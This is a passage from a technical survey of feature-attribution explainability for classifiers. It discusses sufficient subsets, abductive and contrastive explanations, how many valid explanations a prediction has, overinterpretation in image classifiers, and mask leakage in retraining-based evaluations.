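This is the closest to an equal-compute test on images, and discrete search won clearly, even though iGOS++ had more chances. iGOS++ was counted as correcting an answer if the top-ranked regions from its mask produced the corrected answer at any cutoff, while TRACE could submit only one set. The comparison of running times is less certain. Gu and colleagues ran iGOS++ with memory-saving settings, and for LLaVA these included recomputing intermediate values, which slows the backward pass. They also ran the models on one masked image at a time, although TRACE could have run faster by testing many sets together.

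Another experiment, on 100 photographs, used a relaxed mask to choose the first regions for a greedy search. Greedy search scored 0.839 on its own, between 0.812 and 0.821 when it started from the rounded masks, about 0.826 from random regions and 0.872 from TRACE. As in the text experiment, random choices beat a mask optimized by gradient descent. But this mask was optimized for only 25 steps, and its objective also rewarded deletion, while TRACE optimized only preservation.

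Beating iGOS++ does not show that discrete search beats gradient-optimized masks in general. In tests by Trędowicz and colleagues, SEAMS clearly beat both iGOS++ and the fixed-size masks of 2019 at a similar number of passes. Even its 600-pass run, which took only 4.9 seconds per image, beat both. SEAMS and TRACE both date from July 2026, and neither paper tests the other's method.

### What a fair test on images would need

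A fair test would give both methods the same features. The discrete searches in these image experiments chose among a few dozen regions, while SEAMS adjusts a weight for each of 50,176 pixels. With 1,000 passes and one swap per pass, local search could swap at most 1,000 of those pixels, whereas each gradient step can change every weight. Discrete search may well lose its advantage between 64 regions and 50,176 pixels, so the test should include several numbers of features in that range.

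Both methods should fill removed regions the same way and optimize the same objective, with no reward for smoothness or deletion that applies to only one of them. The compute budget should include backward passes, which Gu and colleagues leave out when they count model runs. The test should also report time, because discrete searches can run many candidates at once. The gradient method should be allowed to use part of its budget to restart and to check rounded masks, then return the best one. Both methods need equally careful tuning for each model.

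The comparison should report the size of the smallest sufficient subset each method finds, and recheck each subset with a filling that neither method used during its search. It should include random search as a baseline, and a hybrid in which gradient descent proposes a mask and local search improves the rounded version. The hybrid is worth testing because gradients may be most useful for narrowing down tens of thousands of pixels before local search starts swapping them.

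## What it means that many answers are valid

Two sufficient subsets of the same size can contain different features. The lender's applicant (1,1,1,0), who needs 3 points, has four abductive explanations: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4}. The lender could prove either that a job and savings were enough or that a job and no recent default were enough.

None of the three searches returns every valid answer. SIScollection misses subsets that overlap with one it has already found, and the deletion algorithm returns one set, which depends on the traversal order. Gradient descent also ends at one mask, which is often only a local optimum and may blend several answers. For example, the mask (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) is just enough to reach a threshold of 5 points, as are the subsets {1,2} and {1,3}. A reader can't tell from this mask whether the applicant needed both savings and a guarantor or only one of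 them.

### Counting the explanations of a photograph

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens in image classification. They ran VGGNet, a convolutional network, on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set and divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They counted a set of patches as an explanation if the network kept at least 90% of its original confidence with all other patches set to zero, and if no proper subset of those patches was enough to meet the same threshold.

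They looked for these sets with beam search, which develops several candidates at once. With a beam width of 3, the search starts from the three patches that a saliency map (a heat map of important regions) rates highest. From each candidate it makes 15 new ones, each with one additional highly rated patch. It runs the network on all 45, keeps the three that give the highest confidence, and repeats until the candidates reach the 90% level.

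For 80% of the photographs, ten patches (about a fifth of the area) or fewer were enough. Shitole and colleagues compared this with two other methods: Grad-CAM, which computes a heat map from a single backward pass, and I-GOS, the gradient-optimized mask that preceded iGOS++. With ten patches, each explained only about 50% of the photographs. The methods did not use equal compute, since even the narrowest beam took 11 seconds per photograph, compared with 5 for I-GOS and 3 for Grad-CAM. I-GOS also had a different goal. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) point out in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* that only its successor added an objective for regions that preserve the prediction.

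Many photographs had more than one explanation, but the published figures conflict. With a beam width of 15, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 explanations per photograph if no two may share a patch, and 4.51 if two may share one. But they also report that, without shared patches, 79% of photographs had only one explanation and 15% had two, which implies an average of about 1.2. A later review by the same group, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), found more than one explanation for about 30% of 5,000 photographs, even with one shared patch allowed. The averages of 1.87 and 4.51 are therefore probably too high.

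The count also depends on what qualifies as an explanation. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object that the 90% rule doesn't require the network to predict the same class. If the network was only 30% confident in the full photograph, a set of patches passes at 27%, even if another class scores higher. Their program, MULTEX, requires the same top class. It uncovers a small circle of the image at a random position, enlarges or moves it until the network predicts the original class, and removes unnecessary pixels. It repeats this from other positions to find more explanations. The table shows how many non-overlapping explanations MULTEX found for 3,923 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50 network.

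| Requirement | One | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, at least 90% of the original confidence | 52% | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| Same class | 8% | 18% | 27% | 47% |

Dropping the confidence requirement raised the share of photographs with several explanations from 48% to 92%. A count of explanations is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for what qualifies as one. The count also changes for the lender's applicant, who has four abductive explanations at ε = 0.6 and six at ε = 0.7.

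### Showing people several explanations

A long list of overlapping patch sets is hard to read, so Shitole and colleagues arrange a few of them in a structured attention graph. At the top they put three explanations that overlap as little as possible. Below each one, they show the patches that remain after removing one, along with the network's confidence, and they repeat this until the confidence falls below 40%. One graph shows why the network misclassified a seashore as a shopping cart. Its confidence in "shopping cart" was 52% from a coastal fence alone and more than 83% from the fence and its reflection.

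They tested these graphs on 60 engineering students, split into three groups that saw the graphs, I-GOS maps or Grad-CAM maps. Each of the ten questions showed two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which one the network would be more likely to assign to the original class. Students with the graphs got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5 expected from guessing. The students with the graphs needed more time, but unlike the other two groups, they were less confident when they were wrong.

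Another 40 participants used reduced versions of the graphs, either without interactive highlighting or with only the three explanations at the top. Participants scored significantly lower with either version than with the full graph, so part of the benefit came from seeing how the confidence changed as patches disappeared.

The test favoured the graphs, because they list the network's confidence for combinations of patches and the questions were about such combinations. Clicking on an answer also highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. The results show that an ordinary saliency map leaves out information about combinations, but not that the students could predict what the network would do with a new photograph.

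### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

Contrastive explanations provide a systematic way to find every explanation under robust sufficiency. They are subset-minimal sets of features whose change can alter the prediction. For example, the applicant (1,1,1,0) scores 7 and needs 3. Changing both x1 and x2 lowers the score to 2 and the output becomes no, but changing either one alone isn't enough, so {1,2} is a contrastive explanation.

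*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a list, and it is minimal if removing any of its features would make it miss at least one of those sets. The theorem follows from Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems.

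A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, changing the features in that explanation can alter the prediction while S stays fixed, so S isn't sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, changing some features outside S can alter the prediction, and those features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S.

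For this applicant, the contrastive explanations are {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4}, the same sets as the abductive ones. They match only because of the particular numbers in this example. Changing all four features would lower the score by 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 points. A set can alter the prediction if changing it lowers the score by at least 5. A set is sufficient if changing the other features can lower the score by at most 4, which also means that its own features account for at least 5 of the 9 points.

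At a threshold of 5 points, the two lists differ. The applicant can now lose only 2 points, so the contrastive explanations are {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}. A set that hits all of these must contain x1 and two of the other three features, so the abductive explanations are {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}.

### Listing every explanation

One way to list all the explanations is to extend the search for a minimum explanation described earlier. When a proposed set isn't sufficient, the program now reduces the features changed in the counterexample to a contrastive explanation, and every later proposal must include at least one feature from it. When a set is sufficient, the program records it as an abductive explanation and skips every later set that contains it. At a threshold of 5 points, the search could go as follows.

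| Proposed set | Sufficient? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | contrastive: {1} |
| {1} | no | contrastive: {2,3} |
| {1,2} | no | contrastive: {3,4} |
| {1,3} | no | contrastive: {2,4} |
| {1,2,3} | yes | abductive: {1,2,3} |
| {1,2,4} | yes | abductive: {1,2,4} |
| {1,3,4} | yes | abductive: {1,3,4} |

Every set that hits all four contrastive explanations contains an abductive one, so both lists are complete. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that collecting contrastive examples first is often faster, even if the goal is only a minimum explanation.

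Ignatiev and colleagues listed all explanations for every distinct example in six datasets. The models were boosted trees with 50 trees per class.

| Dataset | Abductive explanations per example | Contrastive explanations per example | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (lending) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 s |
| Reoffending (compas) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 s |
| Spam | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 s |
| Income (adult) | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 s |
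| Reoffending (recidivism) | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 s |
| Credit (german) | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 s |

An applicant in the German credit data who receives one abductive explanation usually sees one of dozens. There were more contrastive explanations, but they tended to be smaller, and many had only one feature.

In the worst case, the list is far too long to compute. No subset-minimal set can contain another, so a theorem by Sperner limits the list to C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) sets, the number of ways to choose half of n features. For four features the limit is 6, and the applicant example reaches it at ε = 0.7, where all six pairs are subset-minimal. For 49 patches the limit is about 6 × 10^13. Chockler and colleagues show that an image classifier can also reach the limit, for example when it tests whether at least half of the pixels are green and is given an entirely green image. They also prove that, in the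 worst case, finding a second explanation is no easier than finding the first.

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all the contrastive explanations of a decision tree's prediction can be computed in polynomial time. The same is not true of abductive explanations. For large neural networks, computing a single verified explanation can take hours, so listing them all is infeasible.

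### Turning the list into scores

One can summarize a long list by scoring each feature. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for this with another loan model. The model approves applicants who are over 20 and want the money for education, applicants with a credit score above 700, and applicants with more than 50,000 in the bank. If an applicant meets all these conditions, the approval has three abductive explanations: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. An applicant who sees only the first can't tell whether the credit score played any role.

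Biradar and colleagues compare three scores. The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain a feature. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) divides this count by the total number of explanations and calls the result formal feature attribution. The Deegan-Packel index adds 1/|S| for every explanation S that contains the feature, so smaller explanations count for more. The responsibility index is 1/|S| for the smallest explanation S that contains the feature. The first two indices come from the study of voting power, where a minimal winning coalition of voters corresponds to an abductive explanation.

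| Model and feature | Share of explanations | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's rule (3 points): x1 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Lender's rule (3 points): x2, x3 or x4 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Loan model: age or purpose | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Loan model: credit score or bank balance | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

All three scores give zero to a feature that appears in no explanation, which SHAP doesn't guarantee. Biradar and colleagues prove that each score is the only one with a particular set of properties, but they don't establish which properties matter most. The share gives age and credit score the same value, although the credit score is sufficient alone. Responsibility gives all four of the lender's features the same value, although x1 is in three of the four explanations.

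Scores also don't show which features belong together. If the explanations are {1,2} and {3,4}, each feature appears in half of them, so its share is 1/2. The shares are the same if the explanations are {1,3} and {2,4}, but then {1,2} is not sufficient.

Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, call the share an "unbiased" measure of a feature's influence. They explain the decisions of finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. One of their automata rejects the word "accc", and this decision has two abductive explanations. One consists of the first and second letters, and the other of the first and fourth, so the four letters have shares of 1, 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The measure is unbiased in that nobody chooses which explanation to show, but giving every explanation equal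 weight is also a choice.

Equal weights cause problems when features are related. Suppose a model approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Each feature has a share of 1/2. If the file records the income in two columns that always agree, and the model accepts either, there are three explanations and the guarantor's share drops to 1/3, although the applicant's situation hasn't changed. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring such constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. They compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that each one explains. The two income explanations cover the same applicants, so one of them can be dropped.

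*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) derives general rules from explanations of individual predictions. The models it studies classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The method computes one abductive explanation per node and trains decision trees on these explanations to obtain the rules. These rules matched the model's predictions up to 30.2% better than an earlier method's rules, and there were up to 83.8% fewer of them. But the explanations were computed with a single traversal order, and another order could lead to different rules.

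### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

A complete list also shows which features are necessary for the prediction. If a single feature is a contrastive explanation, every abductive explanation must contain it, so it is necessary. At 5 points, x1 is necessary for the lender's applicant, and at 3 points no feature is. One can also find the necessary features without the full list by letting each feature vary on its own and checking whether the prediction can change. This takes one verifier call per feature, and the calls can run in parallel.

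A feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. According to the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), the relevant features are exactly those that appear in at least one contrastive explanation.

Irrelevant features can still matter for how to change the outcome. In their 2026 paper on counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues use a model that outputs yes if x1 and x2 are both 1 or if x3 is 1. For the input (1,0,0), the output is no. The only abductive explanation is {2,3}, and the contrastive ones are {2} and {3}. None of them includes x1, so x1 is irrelevant. Setting x3 to 1 guarantees a yes whatever the other features are, but setting x2 to 1 guarantees it only if x1 stays at 1. The paper therefore proposes explanations that state both what to change and what to keep, which distinguishes {2}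 from {3} even though they are the same size.

### Choosing the convenient answer

The best argument for treating multiplicity as a defect is that whoever provides the explanation can choose which one to give. Suppose a lender rejects everyone from a certain district and everyone with a low income. An applicant with a low income from that district has two abductive explanations, the district and the income. The lender can cite only the income, and a verifier will confirm that it was enough for the rejection. The applicant may then find a better-paid job, apply again and be rejected because of the district.

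The lender can easily keep the district out of the explanation by putting it first in the deletion algorithm's traversal order. The algorithm then frees the district because the income is still fixed. The lender can leave out any group of features this way if the group contains no contrastive explanation, since the remaining features are then sufficient. For the applicant (1,1,1,0) at 3 points, the lender could leave out any single feature, or both x2 and x3, but not both x1 and x2.

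Asking for a contrastive explanation would help in the district example, because the only contrastive explanation is {district, income}. It might not help for the applicant (1,1,1,0), because the lender could give {1,2} as the abductive explanation and {1,3} as the contrastive one, and never mention x4. To find out whether a sensitive feature played a role, an auditor should ask whether it is relevant, meaning that at least one valid explanation contains it.

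Choosing among explanations can also serve the person who receives them. Biradar and colleagues describe earlier work that selects an explanation according to the explainer's preferences, and Ignatiev and colleagues suggested in 2018 that users could state their own. A bank, for example, could favour explanations that use features applicants understand. Minimality alone often leaves ties. *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing* (2026), which studies abduction in logic rather than in classifiers, gives a case where neither subset-minimality nor smallest size picks out a single answer, and adds a priority order. Because someone has to set the priorities, they should be public and fixed before the decision.

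Another criterion for choosing among valid explanations is the model's confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that an abductive explanation guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. With {1,2} fixed, the lender's score can fall to 3, exactly the threshold, but with {2,3,4} fixed, it can't fall below 4. The larger explanation leaves a wider margin, so the smallest one isn't always the best choice.

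### Redundant evidence

Several explanations can also reveal something about the model that a user would miss by seeing only one. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "tennis racket". Two of the explanations contain part of the racket, but a third consists of part of the player's shorts, and the network's confidence in the label is slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for the racket explanations (about 0.23).

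Ignatiev and colleagues used contrastive explanations to find a similar flaw. They trained boosted trees to distinguish real MNIST digits from digits made by an image generator. For one real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge was often enough to alter the prediction. The generator tends to leave a few grey pixels there, and the model had learned to rely on them.

Jiang and colleagues compared whole networks by their number of explanations. They ran beam search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 49 patches, with the same 90% rule as Shitole and colleagues. They also counted how many subsets of each explanation kept at least half the original confidence. Distilled networks learn partly by imitating another network, here a convolutional one. The last two rows show the same network with different normalization, the step that rescales values inside a network.

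| Network | Explanations per image | Patches per explanation | Subsets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| ConvNeXt-T-3, layer normalization | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3,090 |
| ConvNeXt-T-3, batch normalization | 9.3 | 6.5 | 673 |

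Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways that networks recognize a partly hidden object. A disjunctive network needs only a few patches and can use another combination if one is missing, while a compositional network combines evidence from many patches and loses only a little confidence when one disappears. Most of the convolutional and distilled networks were more disjunctive, and the other transformers were more compositional.

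Explanation size accounts for part of the difference in the last column, because an explanation with eight patches has four times as many subsets as one with six. Size can't explain the difference between the two ConvNeXt rows, where the explanations are almost equally large. Switching to batch normalization reduced the number of subsets by 78%, and it had the same effect on a transformer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few strong internal signals dominate the prediction, but they leave open whether this is good or bad. Relying on a few patches may make a network easier to fool, but the more disjunctive networks had only about two more explanations per image as backup.

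## Whether a small sufficient subset shows what the model relies on

Part of a tennis player's shorts was enough for ResNet50 to predict "tennis racket". The network may also use clothing as evidence when given the whole photograph, or it may just happen to give this answer when almost everything else is missing. Both explanations are possible for any subset that a search finds by masking, and the image classifiers that Carter, Jain and colleagues tested in 2021 show how much it matters which one is right.

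"Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies" uses the term overinterpretation for a classifier that finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where a person sees nothing meaningful. The evidence can still be statistically valid. The paper cites a cancer classifier that based its decisions on rulers, which appeared in the images when a dermatologist already suspected cancer. Such a model can score well on test images from the same source and fail on images from other sources.

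### Accuracy on 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues ran backward selection on every image in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In each image, they kept the 5% of pixels that this procedure would remove last, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to zero. They tested the original networks on these images and trained new networks on these images alone. For comparison, they did the same with 5% of pixels picked at random.

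| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained on selected 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The networks lost almost no accuracy when they saw only the selected pixels. At a confidence threshold of 99%, the average sufficient subset was even smaller, with only 22 to 26 pixels. Four people who looked at 100 of the images showing only 5% of the pixels named the right class 19% of the time. They reached 40% with 30% of the pixels and 68% with half of them, compared with about 94% for people who see full images.

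Overconfident networks could reach a 99% threshold too easily, so Carter, Jain and colleagues also rescaled the networks' confidence to match their accuracy. For ResNet18, the average subset grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. For VGG16, it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but the network still reached the threshold on only 23 test images.

The ImageNet experiments used Batched Gradient SIS, the faster search that orders pixels by the gradient. On average, 9% of a photograph's pixels were enough for an Inception v3 network to reach 90% confidence, and the average for each class ranged from 1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. The selected pixels often lay along the border of the image. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

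Inception v3 classified 73.9% of the photographs correctly from a selected 10% of the pixels, compared with 77.2% from full images. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 45.1%, so the CIFAR-10 result does not hold for every network and dataset.

### Real patterns that people cannot see

Carter, Jain and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real patterns in the data, mainly because a new network trained on those pixels can classify new test images correctly. It could not do this if the original network's confidence were only a quirk of that network. They add that an explanation method should report such pixels even if they look like nonsense. A method that favours recognisable regions, as smoothness penalties do for gradient-optimized masks, could make a flawed model look sensible.

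The size of the subsets is also evidence about how the networks treat full images, because the subsets were consistently smaller for images that a network misclassified. This is surprising, since the networks were less confident about those images, and lower confidence should make it harder to reach the threshold with few pixels. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) reports that models with more non-overlapping sufficient subsets per image are more accurate. Neither link to accuracy would be easy to explain if the subsets were purely accidents of masking.

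Averaging the outputs of five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% and made the sufficient subsets larger than those of the individual networks. Carter, Jain and colleagues suggest that the individual networks rely on different patterns, so a subset for the combined model has to contain several of them at once.

The other change was input dropout, which sets each pixel to zero with 20% probability during training and testing. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary images by one percentage point, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other corruptions. The paper suggests that dropout disrupts the meaningless patterns. But both changes would also enlarge the subsets if the small ones were sufficient only by accident. Several networks rarely respond to the same subset by accident, and a network trained with missing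 pixels should respond less erratically when pixels are missing.

### Inputs the network happens to accept

On the rival reading, a heavily masked image is unlike anything the network saw in training. The original networks did no better than guessing when given a random 5% of the pixels, but new networks learned to classify about half of such images correctly, so the pixels contained useful information that the original networks could not use. The original networks' answers on masked images may therefore be largely arbitrary, and backward selection tests more than 500,000 masked versions of each image to find ones that get the desired answer.

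Subsets also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data but from different random initial values, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. Carter, Jain and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns and that each network learns some of them. The low transfer is just as consistent with each network responding to unfamiliar images in a different, arbitrary way.

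The search chose the pixels for one particular network. People got 19% right without any practice, which is not far below the 26% that an almost identical network got. The tests used different samples of images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gap between 95% and 19% is mostly due to the pixels having been chosen for that network rather than for people.

On average, the networks were 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident in the 5% subsets than in the full images. Carter, Jain and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overinterpretation, but a perfect model could show the same effect. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that selecting features for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is given the full input, even if all the probabilities are correct. Suppose a patient has one test result that points to an illness and another that points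 away from it. A doctor who sees only the first will think the illness more likely than a doctor who sees both. Backward selection removes evidence against the prediction early, so we should expect confidence to rise.

The border pixels on ImageNet are also weak evidence that Inception v3 relies mainly on the background. When Carter, Jain and colleagues ran Batched Gradient SIS on CIFAR-10, it selected more pixels near the edges than the original search did for the same networks. Both searches return valid subsets, as the researchers point out, but the location of the pixels may depend on the search as well as the model.

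### Why retraining does not settle the question

A new network can learn from the selected pixels' colours, which are part of the original image, or from their positions, which the search chose. The positions alone could carry about 288 bits of information when 51 pixels are chosen out of 1,024, and naming one of ten classes takes fewer than four bits.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, and let I measure how much one variable reveals about another. Then

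I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained network can learn from the masked image. The first term on the right is the information the pixel values add once the mask is known, and the second is the information in the mask by itself. The last term is close to zero if every removed pixel has the same fixed value, because the mask is then visible in the image. All the information the mask carries about the class then counts as if it came from the pixels.

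Rong and colleagues tested how much a mask reveals about an image's class by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. The masks came from attribution methods such as integrated gradients. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. To hide the mask, they propose filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise.

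Leakage is possible even when the selected features are irrelevant. Some methods that learn to select pixels have explained MNIST digits with a single black background pixel, whose position predicted the digit with more than 90% accuracy (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024, *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*). *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) first reported this problem.

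Carter, Jain and colleagues took one precaution. They selected pixels for the class that the network predicted, not for the true class, so the selection could not reveal the right answer for an image that the network got wrong. But it could still reveal the prediction, which was right about 95% of the time for ResNet18. Their own supplementary results suggest that it did. They trained networks on pixels that a different network had selected:

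| Pixels selected by | Its accuracy on them | Network trained on them | Accuracy of the trained network | Same architecture on full images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

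The accuracy depends on which network selected the pixels and very little on which network learned from them. ResNet20 was more accurate with 51 pixels selected by ResNet18 than with whole images. The gap was wider on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, where ResNet20 reached 75.1% with the selected pixels and 69.4% with whole images. Carter, Jain and colleagues take these results as evidence that the patterns are not specific to one architecture. A simpler explanation is that the choice of pixels encodes ResNet18's prediction, which ResNet20 learns to recover.

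This doesn't show how much of the information about the prediction is in the positions of the selected pixels and how much is in their colours. Training a network on the masks alone would help to answer that. Another useful test would be to train a network on random 5% subsets of pixels and then test it on the selected subsets. That network would have learned to handle missing pixels, but it would have had no chance to learn a code linking the choice of pixels to the prediction. *Have We Learned to Explain?* recommends this kind of evaluator. Carter, Jain and colleagues report neither test.

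Their random subsets give a result without leakage, because random positions reveal nothing about the class. The 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that a few scattered pixels contain real information. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for selected pixels. Random pixels did slightly better at placing the right class among the top five guesses, at 85.4% compared with 83.7%. Most of the retrained network's accuracy on ImageNet therefore needs no special patterns. A tenth of a 299-by-299-pixel photograph is still almost 9,000 pixels, about as many as in a 95-by-95 picture.

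A retrained network is also a different model, so even if it learns a real pattern from the selected pixels, the original network may not use that pattern when classifying the whole image. Carter, Jain and colleagues make a similar point about the networks they trained on 5% subsets, which classified only 21% to 42% of full images correctly.

### Features that a selection hides

Puli and colleagues turn the idea of leakage into a definition. Let e(x) be the set of features that a method selects for input x, and y the label. The method is encoding if, for some selected set v with values a,

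P(y | x_v = a, e(x) = v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

Knowing that the method chose these features tells you something about the label that their values don't. In one of the paper's examples, three features a, b and c are fair coin flips. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. A method that shows only a when c is 1, and only b when c is 0, seems to work well, because when it shows a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. But knowing a = 1 alone would make this probability only 0.7. The increase comes from c, which determines the feature the method shows but isn't in the explanation.

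They give a medical example with the same structure. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that includes only the scan or the X-ray omits the blood test that determined which one was useful.

According to *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), the same visible values should lead to the same prediction whether the method or a random draw selected them. Puli and colleagues prove that some standard evaluations, including ROAR, cannot detect violations of this condition. ROAR removes the selected features, retrains the model and measures how far its accuracy falls. An evaluator trained on random masks does better, but it can still rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one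 when explanations have to be short. The score that Puli and colleagues propose, STRIPE-X, also accounts for how much the selection reveals beyond the values.

### Random seeds and training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues make a different objection to masked inputs, which applies even if nothing leaks. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from data. But a model doesn't learn from its training data how to respond to masked inputs unlike any it has seen, so its response depends heavily on the random seed and on its prior, meaning its tendencies before training.

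Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with the mask token and compares the two outputs. Training never included a lone mask token, so the model's output for one is more or less arbitrary. If that output is "positive", the empty set is baseline-sufficient for every positive word and for no negative word. With another seed, the reverse could be true. The two ResNet18 networks that disagreed on each other's subsets may show the same effect in images, since they differed only in their random initial values.

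As a remedy, Hase and colleagues also train the model on masked inputs. Each training batch contains a second copy of every text, with the same label, in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words remain. This lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. When they removed random words from the test texts, the models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than the standard models.

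Training on masked inputs also made the choice of filling less important. For standard models, hiding words from the attention mechanism or replacing them with the mask token worked best. Zero vectors were up to 10 points worse. Filling the gaps with words from another language model was also regularly worse, although it should produce more natural text. After training on masked inputs, these differences almost disappeared for the fillings that were retested.

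If small subsets were sufficient only by accident, they should stop being sufficient once a model has learned to handle missing words. This is largely what happened on the short SNLI texts. Keeping only the best subsets did not reduce the standard model's confidence, but it reduced the confidence of the model trained on masked text by 14 points on average. On the four datasets with longer texts, the scores changed by less than 3 points, and two of them improved. A small part of a long document can therefore be enough even for a model that is used to missing words.

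A model that has not been trained on inputs with missing words may recover its prediction from words that should not be enough, but it may also need more words than necessary. Vafa and colleagues' greedy explanations became shorter after GPT-2 was trained on such inputs.

The remedy changes the model, so it cannot be used to explain one already in use, and Hase and colleagues do not claim that it completely removes the influence of the seed. Carter, Jain and colleagues' input dropout is a much weaker version, because it hides only a fifth of the pixels, while their test hides 95%.

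### Vision transformers and language models

Carter, Jain and colleagues also ran their search on a vision transformer with 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet and found similar meaningless subsets, but they show only a few examples. *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023), by contrast, reports plausible results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It trains a module to predict which patches of an image a vision transformer needs to produce the same output. The two findings are compatible, because patches are larger than pixels and so easier to recognise, and a trained module can't search each image as thoroughly as backward selection can. A plausible subset is also no better evidence of what the model relies on than an implausible one.

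*DD-CAM* (2026) avoids masked images by removing units inside the network. For a vision transformer, it runs the whole image through all but the last block, then looks for a set of patch tokens (the network's internal representations of the patches) that preserves the prediction and from which no single token can be removed without changing it. Setting a token to zero is better defined than choosing a colour for a missing patch. But the earlier blocks have already mixed information between patches, so a token may carry evidence from anywhere in the image. The result therefore shows which tokens the last block needs, but not which parts of the image would have been enough.

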